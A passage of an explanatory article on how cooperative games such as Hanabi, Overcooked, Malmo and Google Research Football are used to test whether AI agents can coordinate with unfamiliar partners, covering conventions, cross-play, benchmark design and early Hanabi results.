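# Testing AI teammates in cooperative games: Hanabi, Overcooked, Minecraft and football environments

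## Why games are used to test AI teammates

Researchers use cooperative games to test whether a program can work with a partner it has never met. The program, called an agent, joins a person or another program in a card game, a simulated kitchen or a football side, and they win or lose together. Most of these agents learn by practising with copies of themselves, since copies are easy to make and always available. Quite often, agents that play well with their copies have not played well with people, and the reasons are easiest to see in games small enough to work out on paper.

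### Shared payoffs and conventions

In a common-payoff game, every outcome gives all players the same payoff. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives the example of two drivers who approach each other in a country with no traffic rules. Each picks left or right, and both get 1 if they pick the same side and 0 if they don't. Neither driver gains by outwitting the other, so their only difficulty is picking the same side.

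*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats pure common interest as a particularly easy case, because real relationships almost always mix common and conflicting interests. A failure in a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same reward, is therefore more informative than a success.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A driver's policy can be as simple as "always drive on the left". Agents usually acquire their policies through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a reward. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, and each copy adapts to the others' habits.

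Two drivers who learn in this way will settle on one side of the road, but which side depends on the seed, the random starting point of the training run. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Robots from the same run always swerve compatibly, but robots from separate runs crash half the time, and no one could have predicted these crashes from their training scores.

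Swerving left is a convention, a shared way of acting or signalling that works only if the partner follows it too. Some conventions are much less obvious. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes a hypothetical cooking agent whose training partners always brought it onions from the right. If a human brings them from the left, which is just as sensible, the agent may not react properly because it has never seen this happen. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own, some agents learned to give the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no human would guess.

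Researchers use cross-play to measure how much worse agents do with unfamiliar partners. They pair agents from separate training runs and compare the result with the self-play score. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play agents averaged 172 points with their own training partners and 36 with agents from runs that differed only in random seed. In another kitchen, the average fell from 145 to minus 81.

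Newer methods have largely closed this gap. Chirra's team gave the task to coding agents, language models that write a policy as program code and revise it after trial games. In the first of those kitchens, policies written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 198 when paired with themselves and 191 when paired with policies from independent runs. A human partner differs from another run by more than a random seed, and Chirra and colleagues point out that good cross-play between runs of one method is necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with strangers.

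### What a partner's mistake costs

Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small game trees to explain why these programs played well against humans they had not trained with. In each tree, the AI moves left or right, and then the human moves left or right.

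The competitive tree is zero-sum, so whatever the AI wins, the human loses. The AI therefore assumes that the human will make the most damaging reply. On that assumption, going right is the AI's better move, and it expects a payoff of 3 because the human should then go left. The human goes right by mistake, and the AI gets 7 instead.

In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff. The AI goes left because the best outcome, worth 8, is on that branch and it expects the human to help reach it. The human blunders here too and goes left, so both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

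A little notation shows that this is no accident of the numbers. Write u(a, b) for the AI's payoff when it makes move a and the human replies with b. The competitive AI looks for

max over a of [ min over b of u(a, b) ] = 3.

Having made that move, it gets at least 3 whatever the human does. The cooperative AI plans for

max over a of [ max over b of u(a, b) ] = 8,

and then it gets at most 8 whatever the human does. The 3 is a floor and the 8 is a ceiling. A wrong prediction about the human can only help the first agent, and it can only hurt the second.

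This guaranteed minimum rests on a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives each player exactly the amount that player can guarantee against any opponent. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that the equilibria are also interchangeable, so the two players can follow different equilibria and neither loses by it. Self-play therefore only needs to reach one equilibrium of such a game, though an agent whose training stopped short of equilibrium has no such guarantee. In Hanabi, however, one player's part of a good solution may be useless when the partner follows a different one.

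A cooperative agent could also plan for the worst. A driver who tosses a coin to choose a side of the road is guaranteed an average of 0.5 whatever the other driver does, but two drivers who share a convention get an average of 1. Planning for the worst is a poor basis for teamwork because the agent treats its partner as an opponent.

Strength gained through self-play protects an agent against weak opponents but not against partners who act unexpectedly. A driver who keeps right when the agent keeps left has made no mistake, but the payoff still drops from 1 to 0.

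Some agents produced by self-play-like training have worked well with people, in the video game Dota and in a capture-the-flag game. Carroll and colleagues reply that the agents' individual skill may explain those results. One very good player can produce a high team score, so the score is weak evidence of coordination unless the game makes the players need each other. Their own experiments, in a simplified Overcooked, found the predicted drop in performance when agents were paired with models that imitated humans, and a weaker drop when they were paired with real people.

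### Two ways to pose the problem

The older of the two research traditions is ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates who may have been built or trained in any way. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken and extends it to language models that can talk to their partners. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) explains its assumptions with drop-in soccer, where strangers form a team. The agent has had no chance to practise or agree on roles with its teammates. It cannot reprogram them, but its actions may influence them. Everyone wants the team to do well, even if a striker also gets a personal bonus for scoring.

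Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, posed the narrower problem of zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with an unfamiliar partner from the first game, without joint training. For example, suppose several firms build self-driving cars that will have to deal with each other in traffic. The firms may agree in advance on a general learning method, but each trains its cars alone, and the cars must coordinate from their first encounter.

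People routinely do something similar. Bard and colleagues observe that beginners at Hanabi start signalling playable cards in their first game and trust such signals from others.

An example from Hu's team shows the difference between the two problems. Two strangers each pull one of ten unlabeled levers, and they earn 1 point if they choose the same one and nothing otherwise. They can only guess, so they average 0.1 points. Suppose one lever is now worth only 0.9 points. A self-play agent will still learn to pull one of the nine levers worth 1 point, because it earns the full point when paired with its own copy. Two such agents from separate training runs choose the same lever one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11 points. They would do better to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out and a stranger who reasons the same way will pull it too.

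But that holds only for a stranger who reasons in the same way. Treutlein and colleagues consider an ad hoc agent trained with many self-play agents. That agent should choose at random among the nine full-value levers, which earns 0.11 on average, because the 0.9 lever would earn nothing with those partners. Each agent suits the partners its designer had in mind, and neither is the better teammate in general, so the choice of partners for a test determines much of what the test measures.

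Human partners don't fit neatly into either scheme. They aren't arbitrary programs, but nobody has optimised them for zero-shot coordination either. Treutlein's team also found that an optimal method for the original zero-shot formulation has to break ties by an arbitrary rule that all the designers share, even though the formulation was meant to exclude arbitrary agreements. They suggest letting designers share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or seeds. Chirra and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint. People often agree on conventions before they start. Hanabi players study written guides, and in a pickup soccer match somebody decides who goes in goal. A test that forbids all prior agreement leaves those cases out.

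### The formal model

Most of this research describes its games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. "Decentralised" means that each agent decides for itself, "partially observable" that each agent sees only part of the game's state, and "Markov" that the next state depends only on the present state and the moves made in it. Two-player Hanabi illustrates each of these properties.

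| Element | Meaning | In two-player Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The players | Two players |
| States, S | Everything that is true of the game at one moment | Both hands, the order of the deck, the cards on the table, the remaining hints and lives |
| Actions, Aⁱ | The moves open to agent i | Give a hint, play a card or discard one; wait during the partner's turn |
| Transition function, P | The rule that leads from a state and a set of moves to the next state | A correctly played card joins the stack of its colour, and the player draws a new one |
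| Observations, Oⁱ | What agent i perceives | The partner's cards, the table and all hints, but not its own cards |
| Reward, R | The number that all agents receive | A point for each card on the stacks, up to 25; zero if the team loses three lives |
| Starting distribution | The chances of each opening state | The shuffle and the deal |
| Horizon, T | The limit on the number of steps | One last turn each after somebody draws the final card |

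A policy πⁱ in this model takes everything agent i has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible action. The whole history matters, because a hint from five turns ago may still be the only clue to a card. A pair of policies (π¹, π²) has an expected score

J(π¹, π²) = E[ R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T ],

the average total reward over many games. (Some papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so that they count for less.) Suppose run A has produced one pair of policies and run B another. The self-play score of run A is J(π¹_A, π²_A). A cross-play score is J(π¹_A, π²_B). In a study with people, a human replaces the second policy, and nobody can write that policy down.

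Finding even one good pair of policies is hard. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first version 2000) that the finite-horizon problem with two or more agents is complete for nondeterministic exponential time. This means no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although such an algorithm exists for a single agent that sees the whole state. The proof concerns a planner who designs both policies together. A teammate has a different problem, because there may be many excellent pairs and it controls only one of the two policies. It has this problem even when both agents see the whole state. In the simplified Overcooked, both cooks see the entire kitchen, but neither can see the other's policy.

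### What games offer the experimenter

Reinforcement learning needs a defined environment, a set of actions and a reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that video games provide all three. For testing teammates, the shared score matters most. People could argue at length about whether a team in an office or a hospital had done well, but a Hanabi team gets a definite score, such as 21 out of 25.

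Games are also easy to repeat. Chirra and colleagues ran 1,024 games for each pairing of policies, enough to tell whether poor results came from the partnership or from unlucky deals of the cards. Running that many trials with robots in a real kitchen would be impractical.

People play games willingly and leave records that researchers can use. Hanabi has an active online community, and the AH2AC2 bots, a set of test partners for the game, learned from more than 147,000 human games. Other games have less data available. For their simplified Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues had to build a web interface and collect human play themselves, and they recorded about 16 games per kitchen. Game developers can also use the results, since they already replace players who drop out with AI agents.

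A drawback of using a fixed game with shared code is that researchers tend to vary the partner and leave the task alone. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, criticise the field of zero-shot coordination for mostly putting new partners into familiar environments. An agent that copes with an unfamiliar partner in a kitchen where it has practised extensively may not cope in a different kitchen.

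The main environments are fairly recent. Microsoft released Malmo, a research platform built on the block-building game Minecraft, in 2016. Four more environments appeared in 2019: the Hanabi Learning Environment, a simplified version of Overcooked, Google Research Football, and CraftAssist, Facebook's platform for Minecraft assistants that take instructions in ordinary language. Overcooked V2 and the AH2AC2 benchmark followed in 2025, and a benchmark based on the cooperative card game Yokai in 2026.

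## What a game must contain to test coordination

A team can do well in many cooperative games without coordinating much. One strong player may do most of the work, or the players may follow a plan that they memorised in training. Whether a high score is evidence of coordination depends largely on seven features of the game:

- Hidden information: one player knows something that another needs.
- Randomness: the game starts or unfolds differently each time.
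- Communication: players can inform each other through speech, formal signals or actions that the partner sees.
- Incompatible strategies: several ways of playing work well but fail when players mix them, like driving on the left and driving on the right.
- Mutual dependence: neither player can score well alone.
- Pace: players take turns or act at the same time, with more or less time to think.
- Reward: the rules award points, or else people judge the result.

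These features interact. Hidden information, in particular, may test nothing at all if the game has no randomness.

### Memorised plans

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a popular set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent has a limited field of view and steers one army unit against enemies controlled by the game's built-in AI. In principle, the limited view forces the agents to act on incomplete information.

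*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) showed that, in practice, hiding part of a game often doesn't make players rely on what they observe. Suppose that a game always starts in the same state, and that the same moves in the same state always have the same result. If the players repeat every move from the best game that any team could play, they will pass through the same states and get the same score. Each player needs to know only which player it is and how many steps have passed, however much of the game the designer hides.

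An "open-loop" policy ignores what the agent observes, while a "closed-loop" policy responds to it. Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop agents on SMAC, giving them only their identity and the time step. These agents won as often as agents with normal observations on several maps, and failed to learn a good policy on only four. The team then built SMACv2, which randomly picks the units and their starting positions before each battle. Open-loop agents did not learn a good policy on any of its maps.

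But randomness alone doesn't make hidden information matter. Information that no player has can't help the team, and a player doesn't need a teammate to learn what it can infer from its own view. Ellis's team therefore calls partial observability "meaningful" only when one agent sees something that is relevant to another agent's choices and that the other doesn't know and can't infer. Hanabi's hidden cards fit this definition well.

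In SMAC, an agent can usually see any enemy it could attack, because units see farther than they can shoot. In a harder variant of SMACv2, the first agent to spot an enemy may be the only one that can ever see it. The designers also had to remove the game's list of currently legal moves, because it showed each agent which enemies were within range, including enemies the agent wasn't supposed to see.

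The memorised-plan argument applies to teams that train together. A newcomer who doesn't know the plan can ruin it, even in a game with no randomness. The two drivers from different training runs crash even though nothing is hidden from them and nothing in the game is random.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which four agents choose actions and earn points by predicting each other's choices. Agents that received no observations scored about 9, not far below the 9.6 to 10 of agents that could see their neighbours' last moves, because they had settled into fixed patterns together. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs that stepped through a cycle of actions, the score without observations fell to between 4 and 5, and the score of agents that could see fell about as far.

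The researchers also trained new agents alongside such programs, starting each program at a random point in its cycle. Agents with memory now learned to watch and predict their partners. A partner can therefore make a game unpredictable when its rules do not, but only if agents meet such partners in training or in the test.

It's hard to tell from a game's rules whether agents will find a way around its hidden information. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, therefore examined trained agents in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. Memory reliably improved the score in only 16. The researchers also checked whether one agent's private information helped predict its teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate already knew. It helped in one of five kitchens in the original Overcooked, where both cooks see everything, and in nine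 of eleven in OvercookedV2, whose designers added hidden recipes.

But the same check found nothing in Hanabi, where a partner's knowledge is essential. Tessera's team acknowledges that its measures describe what particular agents learned, and that stronger agents might behave differently. This kind of audit can show that a game permits a shortcut, but it can't rule out that the game could require more.

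### The Button Game

When agents do well with their training partners but badly with strangers, researchers usually take this as a sign that the agents learned incompatible conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses a new game, the Button Game, to show that the reason can be much more mundane.

Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of N buttons, and one of 2N light bulbs comes on where Bob can see it. Number the buttons from 0, and count a cat as 0 and a dog as 1. Button a then lights bulb number

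2a + pet.

Alice presses one of three buttons to light a bulb, and Bob looks at the bulb to guess whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Both players get 10 points if he guesses correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't. The buttons light bulbs 0, 2 and 4 for a cat, and bulbs 1, 3 and 5 for a dog. Because an even number always means a cat, Alice can't mislead Bob, and they don't need to agree on what each bulb means.

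Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents by self-play. The pairs succeeded on their own but failed when the researchers mixed them. This can happen if one pair's Alice always presses button 0, because her Bob then sees only bulbs 0 and 1 and learns the right answer for just those two. An Alice from another pair who presses button 2 will light bulb 4 or 5, and Bob's answer will be arbitrary because he never saw those bulbs in training.

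The researchers then trained a Bob as a best response to an Alice who pressed buttons at random, which is the policy that scores highest with her. This Bob saw every bulb and got a perfect score with every Alice.

The self-play agents struggled because of poor state coverage, meaning that they had practised in too few of the situations the game can produce. A person who plays with such an agent will notice this weakness, but it has little to do with coordination, because one way of playing is best for Bob no matter who his partner is. Gessler's team then traced most of the trouble between unfamiliar partners in the original Overcooked to the same cause.

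### The Cat-Dog game

The Button Game is an adaptation of an earlier puzzle from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*. Alice again sees a cat or a dog, but now a wall separates her from Bob, and there is just one light bulb on his side. She has four options:

- turn the light on, for free;
- leave it off, also for free;
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the pet, which costs the team 5 points;
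- bail out, which ends the game with 1 point.

If Alice hasn't bailed out, Bob either guesses or bails out for 0.5 points. As before, a correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

Two players who train together will use the light, because using it loses them no points. They can settle on either "on means cat" or "on means dog", and both codes earn the full 10 points. But a Bob who learned the other code will guess wrong every time. The team's totals when Bob guesses are as follows.

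| Alice's choice | Bob uses the same code | Bob is a stranger, equally likely to use either code |
|---|---|---|
| Signal with the light | 10 | 0 on average |
| Remove the wall | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 |
| Bail out | 1 | 1 |

How sure of Bob should Alice be before she relies on the light? If he reads it as she intends with probability q, the light is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

points on average. This is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. With a stranger q is about 0.5, so she should pay for the wall to come down.

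If Bob can see the cat, he doesn't need to know Alice's habits. Hu and colleagues call such information "grounded". A Hanabi player who is told that a card is green knows for certain that it is green. The player may also infer that the card is safe to play, but that inference holds only if the partner follows a convention of giving colour hints for playable cards.

When Hu's team paired agents from ten self-play runs, about half of the pairings scored 10 and the rest scored minus 10. Wider practice, which solved the Button Game, doesn't help here. Consider an Alice who trains with a Bob who picks among his three options at random. After a light signal he earns (0.5 + 10 − 10)/3, or about 0.17 points on average, and he does no better if she removes the wall because he ignores what he sees. Her best move is to bail out for 1 point, and the agents that Hu's team trained in this way did so. They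 had no reason to learn that a sensible partner would make the wall worth removing. (Off-belief learning, the method that the paper proposes, does find the 5-point solution.)

The Cat-Dog game tests coordination because Alice has to consider what her partner is likely to understand. Codes that earn 10 points with a familiar partner average zero between strangers, and the play that is safe with strangers scores 5 points less with a familiar partner than the codes do. In the Button Game, a Bob who plays perfectly with strangers also plays perfectly with his training partner, so Alice doesn't have to consider what he is likely to understand and the game doesn't test coordination.

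Language models have trouble with it too. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave several models the rules in plain text and told them to play well with independently developed partners. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, after noting that either code was arbitrary, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decided that the light naturally meant a dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, and more capable models were not consistently better. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which pet it saw.

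For such agents, the wording of a game is part of its design, because renaming the options may change the result even if the payoffs stay the same. Some of the programs that language models wrote for the task matched the options to signals in alphabetical order, which pairs "cat" with the first signal. In German, "dog" would get the first signal, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. In another of Hayler's games, the agents could meet at a lever worth 1.01 points or at one with a big red arrow, and they didn't reliably choose the same one.

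The Cat-Dog game is also limited because it rewards caution. When Hayler and colleagues briefly instructed the models to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models began to remove the wall consistently. But in games where the players had time to work out a convention together, the same instruction made them stick to the safe option.

Longer games can test whether partners reach an understanding as they play. In the Card Alignment Game, from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), two players must pick the same card out of five, but each sees the colours and positions scrambled differently. A convention such as "always take the red one" therefore doesn't work, and the players have to find their common card during the game. In some OvercookedV2 kitchens, cooks can learn what a signal means from whether a delivery succeeds. In others, one cook can give up some reward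 to show the other the recipe.

### Dependence, pace and reward

A game reveals little about coordination if each player can ignore the other, even if it has several incompatible strategies. *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition* (2019) describes Mob Chase, a Minecraft game that gives players an explicit choice about whether to depend on a partner. Players who corner an animal together get 1 point, and a player who leaves through an exit instead gets 0.2. If a failed chase earns nothing, chasing is worthwhile only when the partner is more than 20% likely to help finish it.

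Researchers also have to check that the agent being tested has a partner to depend on. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a football simulator that can run with one agent controlling the whole team or a separate agent for each player. If one agent controls the whole team, a win is not evidence that it could play alongside anyone else. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) reports that the original benchmarks covered only the single-agent setting and that later multi-agent studies used inconsistent settings.

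A player who moves second can adapt to what the first has done, so the drivers' problem disappears if one of them commits to a side early enough for the other to see it. Players who act at the same moment may both wait or both advance. Hayler's team built a game around this problem, in which two agents must swap places through a tunnel that fits only one at its narrowest point, and they lose a point each turn. The team modelled it on a video of two Waymo self-driving cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. In fast games, a low score may come from slow reactions or clumsy movement rather than poor coordination.

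Most of these games have a fixed reward, but *CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) has none. Its goal is an assistant that is useful and fun across many tasks, and human players both set the tasks and judge the results. This is closer to how people would use an assistant, but it makes scores harder to compare across studies because they depend on who gave the instructions and who judged the results.

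Malmo leaves nearly all of these choices to the experimenter, who writes a mission file for each task. In *Talking-to-Build* (2025), for example, the file specified a flat world, a single agent, a chat channel and the conditions for ending the mission. A claim that an agent "works in Malmo" therefore means little unless the mission is also described.

No single environment covers all seven features well, and Ellis's team recommends testing on several benchmarks where possible. The table compares the main ones as originally released, and its last row lists the question each one suits best.

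| Feature | Hanabi | Overcooked | OvercookedV2 | Malmo | CraftAssist | Google Research Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | A player's own cards | None | The recipe and anything outside a cook's view | Depends on the mission | What the human player wants | None: agents can observe the full state |
| Randomness | Shuffled deck | None in the kitchen itself | Recipes and, optionally, starting positions | Depends on the mission | Varied requests from people | Chance events during play |
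| Communication | A limited supply of hints, and the choice of moves | Movements and objects left on counters | As in Overcooked, plus a button in some kitchens that reveals the recipe | Movements, and chat if the mission allows it | Dialogue in ordinary language | Movements and passes |
| Incompatible strategies | Many possible meanings for a hint | Few in most kitchens | Many in the kitchens built for the purpose | Depends on the mission | Different people may mean different things by the same words | Different roles and tactics |
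| Mutual dependence | High | Optional in some kitchens, unavoidable in others | High where only one cook can see the recipe | Depends on the mission | The person sets the task and the assistant carries it out | Varies, as a strong player may do much of the work |
| Pace | Turns | Simultaneous moves | Simultaneous moves | Depends on the mission | Set by the conversation | Continuous play, 3,000 frames in a full match |
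| Reward | Points for cards played | Shared points for each dish | Shared points for each correct dish, with an optional penalty for wrong ones | Set by the mission | None; people judge | Goals and match results |
| Question it suits | Can an agent work out what a partner means from very few signals? | Can an agent share space and divide work with a partner? | Can partners pass on information that only one of them has? | How do agents handle a task built to isolate one particular problem? | Can an assistant follow, and learn from, what people tell it? | Can several agents coordinate at speed against opponents? |

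## Hanabi: inferring intentions from few hints

Hanabi players hold their cards facing outwards, so only their teammates can see them. Teammates know which cards a player ought to play, but they may communicate this only by giving formal hints, which are in short supply. The game won the Spiel des Jahres, a prestigious board-game award, in 2013.

### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in red, green, blue, yellow and white. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from the 1 up to the 5, and scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. Each player holds five cards in a game with two or three players, and four cards in a game with four or five.

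On each turn, a player makes one of three moves:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a number and points out all of one teammate's cards that match it. At least one card must match. The hint costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card. This wins back one token, so it is only allowed when the team has fewer than eight.
- Play a card. If it is the next card of its colour, it joins the stack, and a completed stack wins back a token. Otherwise the card goes to the discards and the team loses one of its three lives.

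After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, the team has lost three lives, or the deck has run out and each player has taken one last turn. A team that loses all three lives scores zero.

Discards are risky because some cards are hard to replace. If the team discards both green 2s, it can never play the green 3, 4 or 5 either, so its maximum score drops by four points.

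### Why 29 hints are not enough

Bard and colleagues calculate that two players can give at most 29 hints in a game. The players start with eight hint tokens and can get 21 more by discarding cards and completing stacks.

Of the 50 cards, 25 belong on the stacks and 25 are surplus. When the deck runs out, the two players hold ten cards between them and have one turn each. At best, each of them holds one card that the team still needs and plays it on that last turn. The other eight cards are surplus, and nobody has time to turn them into useful tokens. This leaves 25 − 8 = 17 discards. Completed stacks return only four usable tokens, because the fifth completed stack ends the game. The total is

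8 + 17 + 4 = 29.

Larger teams have fewer hints because more cards are in players' hands at the end. The same calculation gives 25 hints for three or four players and 22 for five.

A player needs to know a card's colour and number to identify it, so identifying the 25 cards that the team wants to play takes 50 facts. One hint can cover several cards, and players don't always need both facts. Any 1 is playable at the start, for example, so teams usually begin by pointing out the 1s. Even so, the team has too few hint tokens to identify every card through the literal content of hints.

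Players learn more from a hint than its literal content by asking why a teammate chose it over another. Suppose that Bob holds a red 1, which the team needs, and a yellow 1, which is useless because yellow already has its 1. If Alice says "1", she points to both cards, and Bob can't tell which to play. If she says "red", she points only to the red 1. Bob then knows only its colour, but Alice would have little reason to mention the card unless he could play it. He might also work out why she avoided the number, and suspect that he holds another 1 that he shouldn't play.

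### A finesse, card by card

Experienced players take this reasoning further in a move called the finesse. In an example from Bard and colleagues, with names added, Alice, Bob and Carol play in that order, and a fourth player is not involved. White has its 1 on the table and yellow has its 1 and 2. Red and blue have no cards yet, and both green 2s have been discarded. Bob's newest card is the red 1, and Carol holds the red 2.

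1. Alice tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2.
2. Carol can't see its colour. The only 2 that would fit on the table is the white one, so she will probably assume that she holds the white 2 and plan to play it.
3. Bob sees that the card is really the red 2. If Carol plays it now, the team will lose a life.
4. Alice can see this as well, so her hint looks like a blunder. It makes sense only if somebody plays the red 1 before Carol's turn, and Bob is the only player who moves before her. He concludes that he must be holding it.
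5. Bob plays his newest card, about which nobody has told him anything. It is the red 1.
6. Carol plays her 2, and it fits.

Alice has used one hint token and the team has played two cards. But if Bob had not understood Alice's hint, the team would have lost a life and one of its two red 2s on Carol's play.

Bard's team argues that players could find this move without an agreed convention, by assuming that Alice meant to be useful. That explains how Bob knows he has the red 1, but not how he knows which of his four cards it is. He needs some rule, such as "the newest card", and a partner with a different rule would play the wrong card. This makes Hanabi a good test of coordination but makes failures hard to interpret, since an agent that misses a finesse may reason badly or follow a different rule.

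### The Hanabi Learning Environment

The Hanabi Learning Environment is the open-source program that most researchers use to run the game. On each turn it gives the agent a string of bits describing what the player can see, and the agent returns the number of its chosen move. A turn takes around 0.1 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so agents can play far more practice games than any human could.

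By default, the observation includes everything that earlier hints have established about each card, including what it can't be. For example, if a hint identifies only a player's first card as red, the observation also records that the player's other cards aren't red. People tend to find remembering all this a dull distraction, and the default setting removes the need to do it. Researchers who want to study memory can switch to a minimal observation without the record. Neither version includes the partner's reason for giving a hint.

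Bard and colleagues proposed two training regimes. The limited regime allows 100 million turns and is meant to reward methods that learn efficiently. The unlimited regime has no cap on practice or computing power. In both, researchers should test an agent over at least 1,000 games and report its average score and its share of perfect games.

The environment also has small versions for finding bugs, including one with two colours and a single life. But a small game may lack the coordination problem of the large one. Hayler and colleagues note that Tiny Hanabi, a separate toy game, has only one best way for a team to play, so they had to change its payoffs to make two conventions equally good.

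### Self-play scores in 2019

The first results compared learning agents with programs that people had written by hand. The table gives average scores for teams of identical agents.

| Agent | How it chooses its moves | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written rules that track what all players know | 22.99 | 20.25 |
| FireFlower | Hand-written conventions similar to those of human players | 22.56 | Not reported |
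| WTFWThat | Hand-written code that packs information for several players into one hint | 19.45 | 24.89 |
| Rainbow | Learned in 100 million turns, with a method developed for Atari games | 20.64 | 15.26 |
| ACHA (Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent) | Learned in 20 billion turns | 22.73 | 16.80 |
| BAD (Bayesian Action Decoder) | Learned, with explicit tracking of what each move reveals to everyone | 23.92 | Not reported |

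BAD was the only learning agent to beat the best hand-written program with two players, and with five players the learning agents scored far below it. More practice didn't reliably help, and Bard's team estimates that ACHA's training took up to 100 years of processor time. The scores also overstate typical performance, because they come from each method's best training run. When the researchers ran ACHA 50 times for two players without its automatic tuning, roughly a third of the runs got stuck below 15 points.

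Average scores hide differences in what the programs were designed to achieve. FireFlower averaged slightly less than SmartBot but got a perfect score in 52.6% of its two-player games, compared with 29.6% for SmartBot. FireFlower's creator designed it to win outright rather than to collect as many points as possible.

WTFWThat's 24.89 depends on a coding trick, which is easiest to follow in a simpler program called HatBot. In a five-player game, the player giving the hint sees four hands and picks a recommended move for each teammate. A teammate can play or discard any of four cards, so there are eight possible recommendations, numbered 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, since the player can name a colour or a number to any of the four. The kind of hint stands for the sum of the four recommendations, after division by 8 and keeping only the remainder:

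m = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) mod 8.

Suppose the recommendations are 3, 5, 0 and 6. Their sum is 14, so m is 6. The second teammate can see the other three hands and work out 3, 0 and 6, which add up to 9. The missing number must be (6 − 9) mod 8 = 5. The other teammates do the same calculation, so a single hint gives all four players their recommendations.

WTFWThat uses a similar code to describe the cards themselves. The saving disappears when there is only one listener, which helps explain why WTFWThat did so much worse with two players. A human could learn HatBot's code, but the code would be useless with a teammate who hadn't learned it. The score of 24.89 shows how much information a team can get from its hints if everybody has agreed on the code beforehand.

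Bard's team had no human scores to compare with these. Online game records are biased because players often quit once a perfect score is out of reach, and people playing in person can pick up clues from each other's eyes and hesitations.

### Partners from other training runs

The same researchers then took ten ACHA agents from separate runs, added the best Rainbow agent, and ran 1,000 games for each pairing. These agents scored 20 or more when playing with copies of themselves but far less with each other, and some scored almost nothing with any of the others.

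The agents went wrong because they gave colour hints different meanings. One ACHA agent used them to tell its partner that it could discard the fourth card. Another used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. A partner that expects the second code but receives the first will try to play a card it should have discarded.

Hand-written programs were no more flexible. SmartBot crashed when the researchers paired it with ACHA, because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's rules treat as impossible. After simple repairs stopped the crashes, the pair scored zero.

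These zeros are partly due to the scoring. Under the published rules, which Bard and colleagues follow, a team that has played 15 cards correctly and then loses its third life gets 0 points. Much of the earlier research would have given it 15. The rule has little effect in self-play, where players rarely misread each other, but it greatly lowers the scores of unfamiliar partners, who misread hints and quickly lose their lives. A score near zero therefore means that the pairs usually lost all their lives, though they may have played some cards correctly first.

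For this reason, some published figures can't be compared. The winner of a 2018 Hanabi competition averaged 20.57 in games with copies of itself, close to Rainbow's 20.64, but the competition counted the cards played before a loss and averaged scores across teams of two to five players. Another program reached 24.92 with five players after its author dropped the rule that a hint must match at least one card.

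### Search and the self-play record

Programs for chess and Go look ahead before they move. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to Hanabi with a method called SPARTA, which starts from a "blueprint", a complete policy that both players know.

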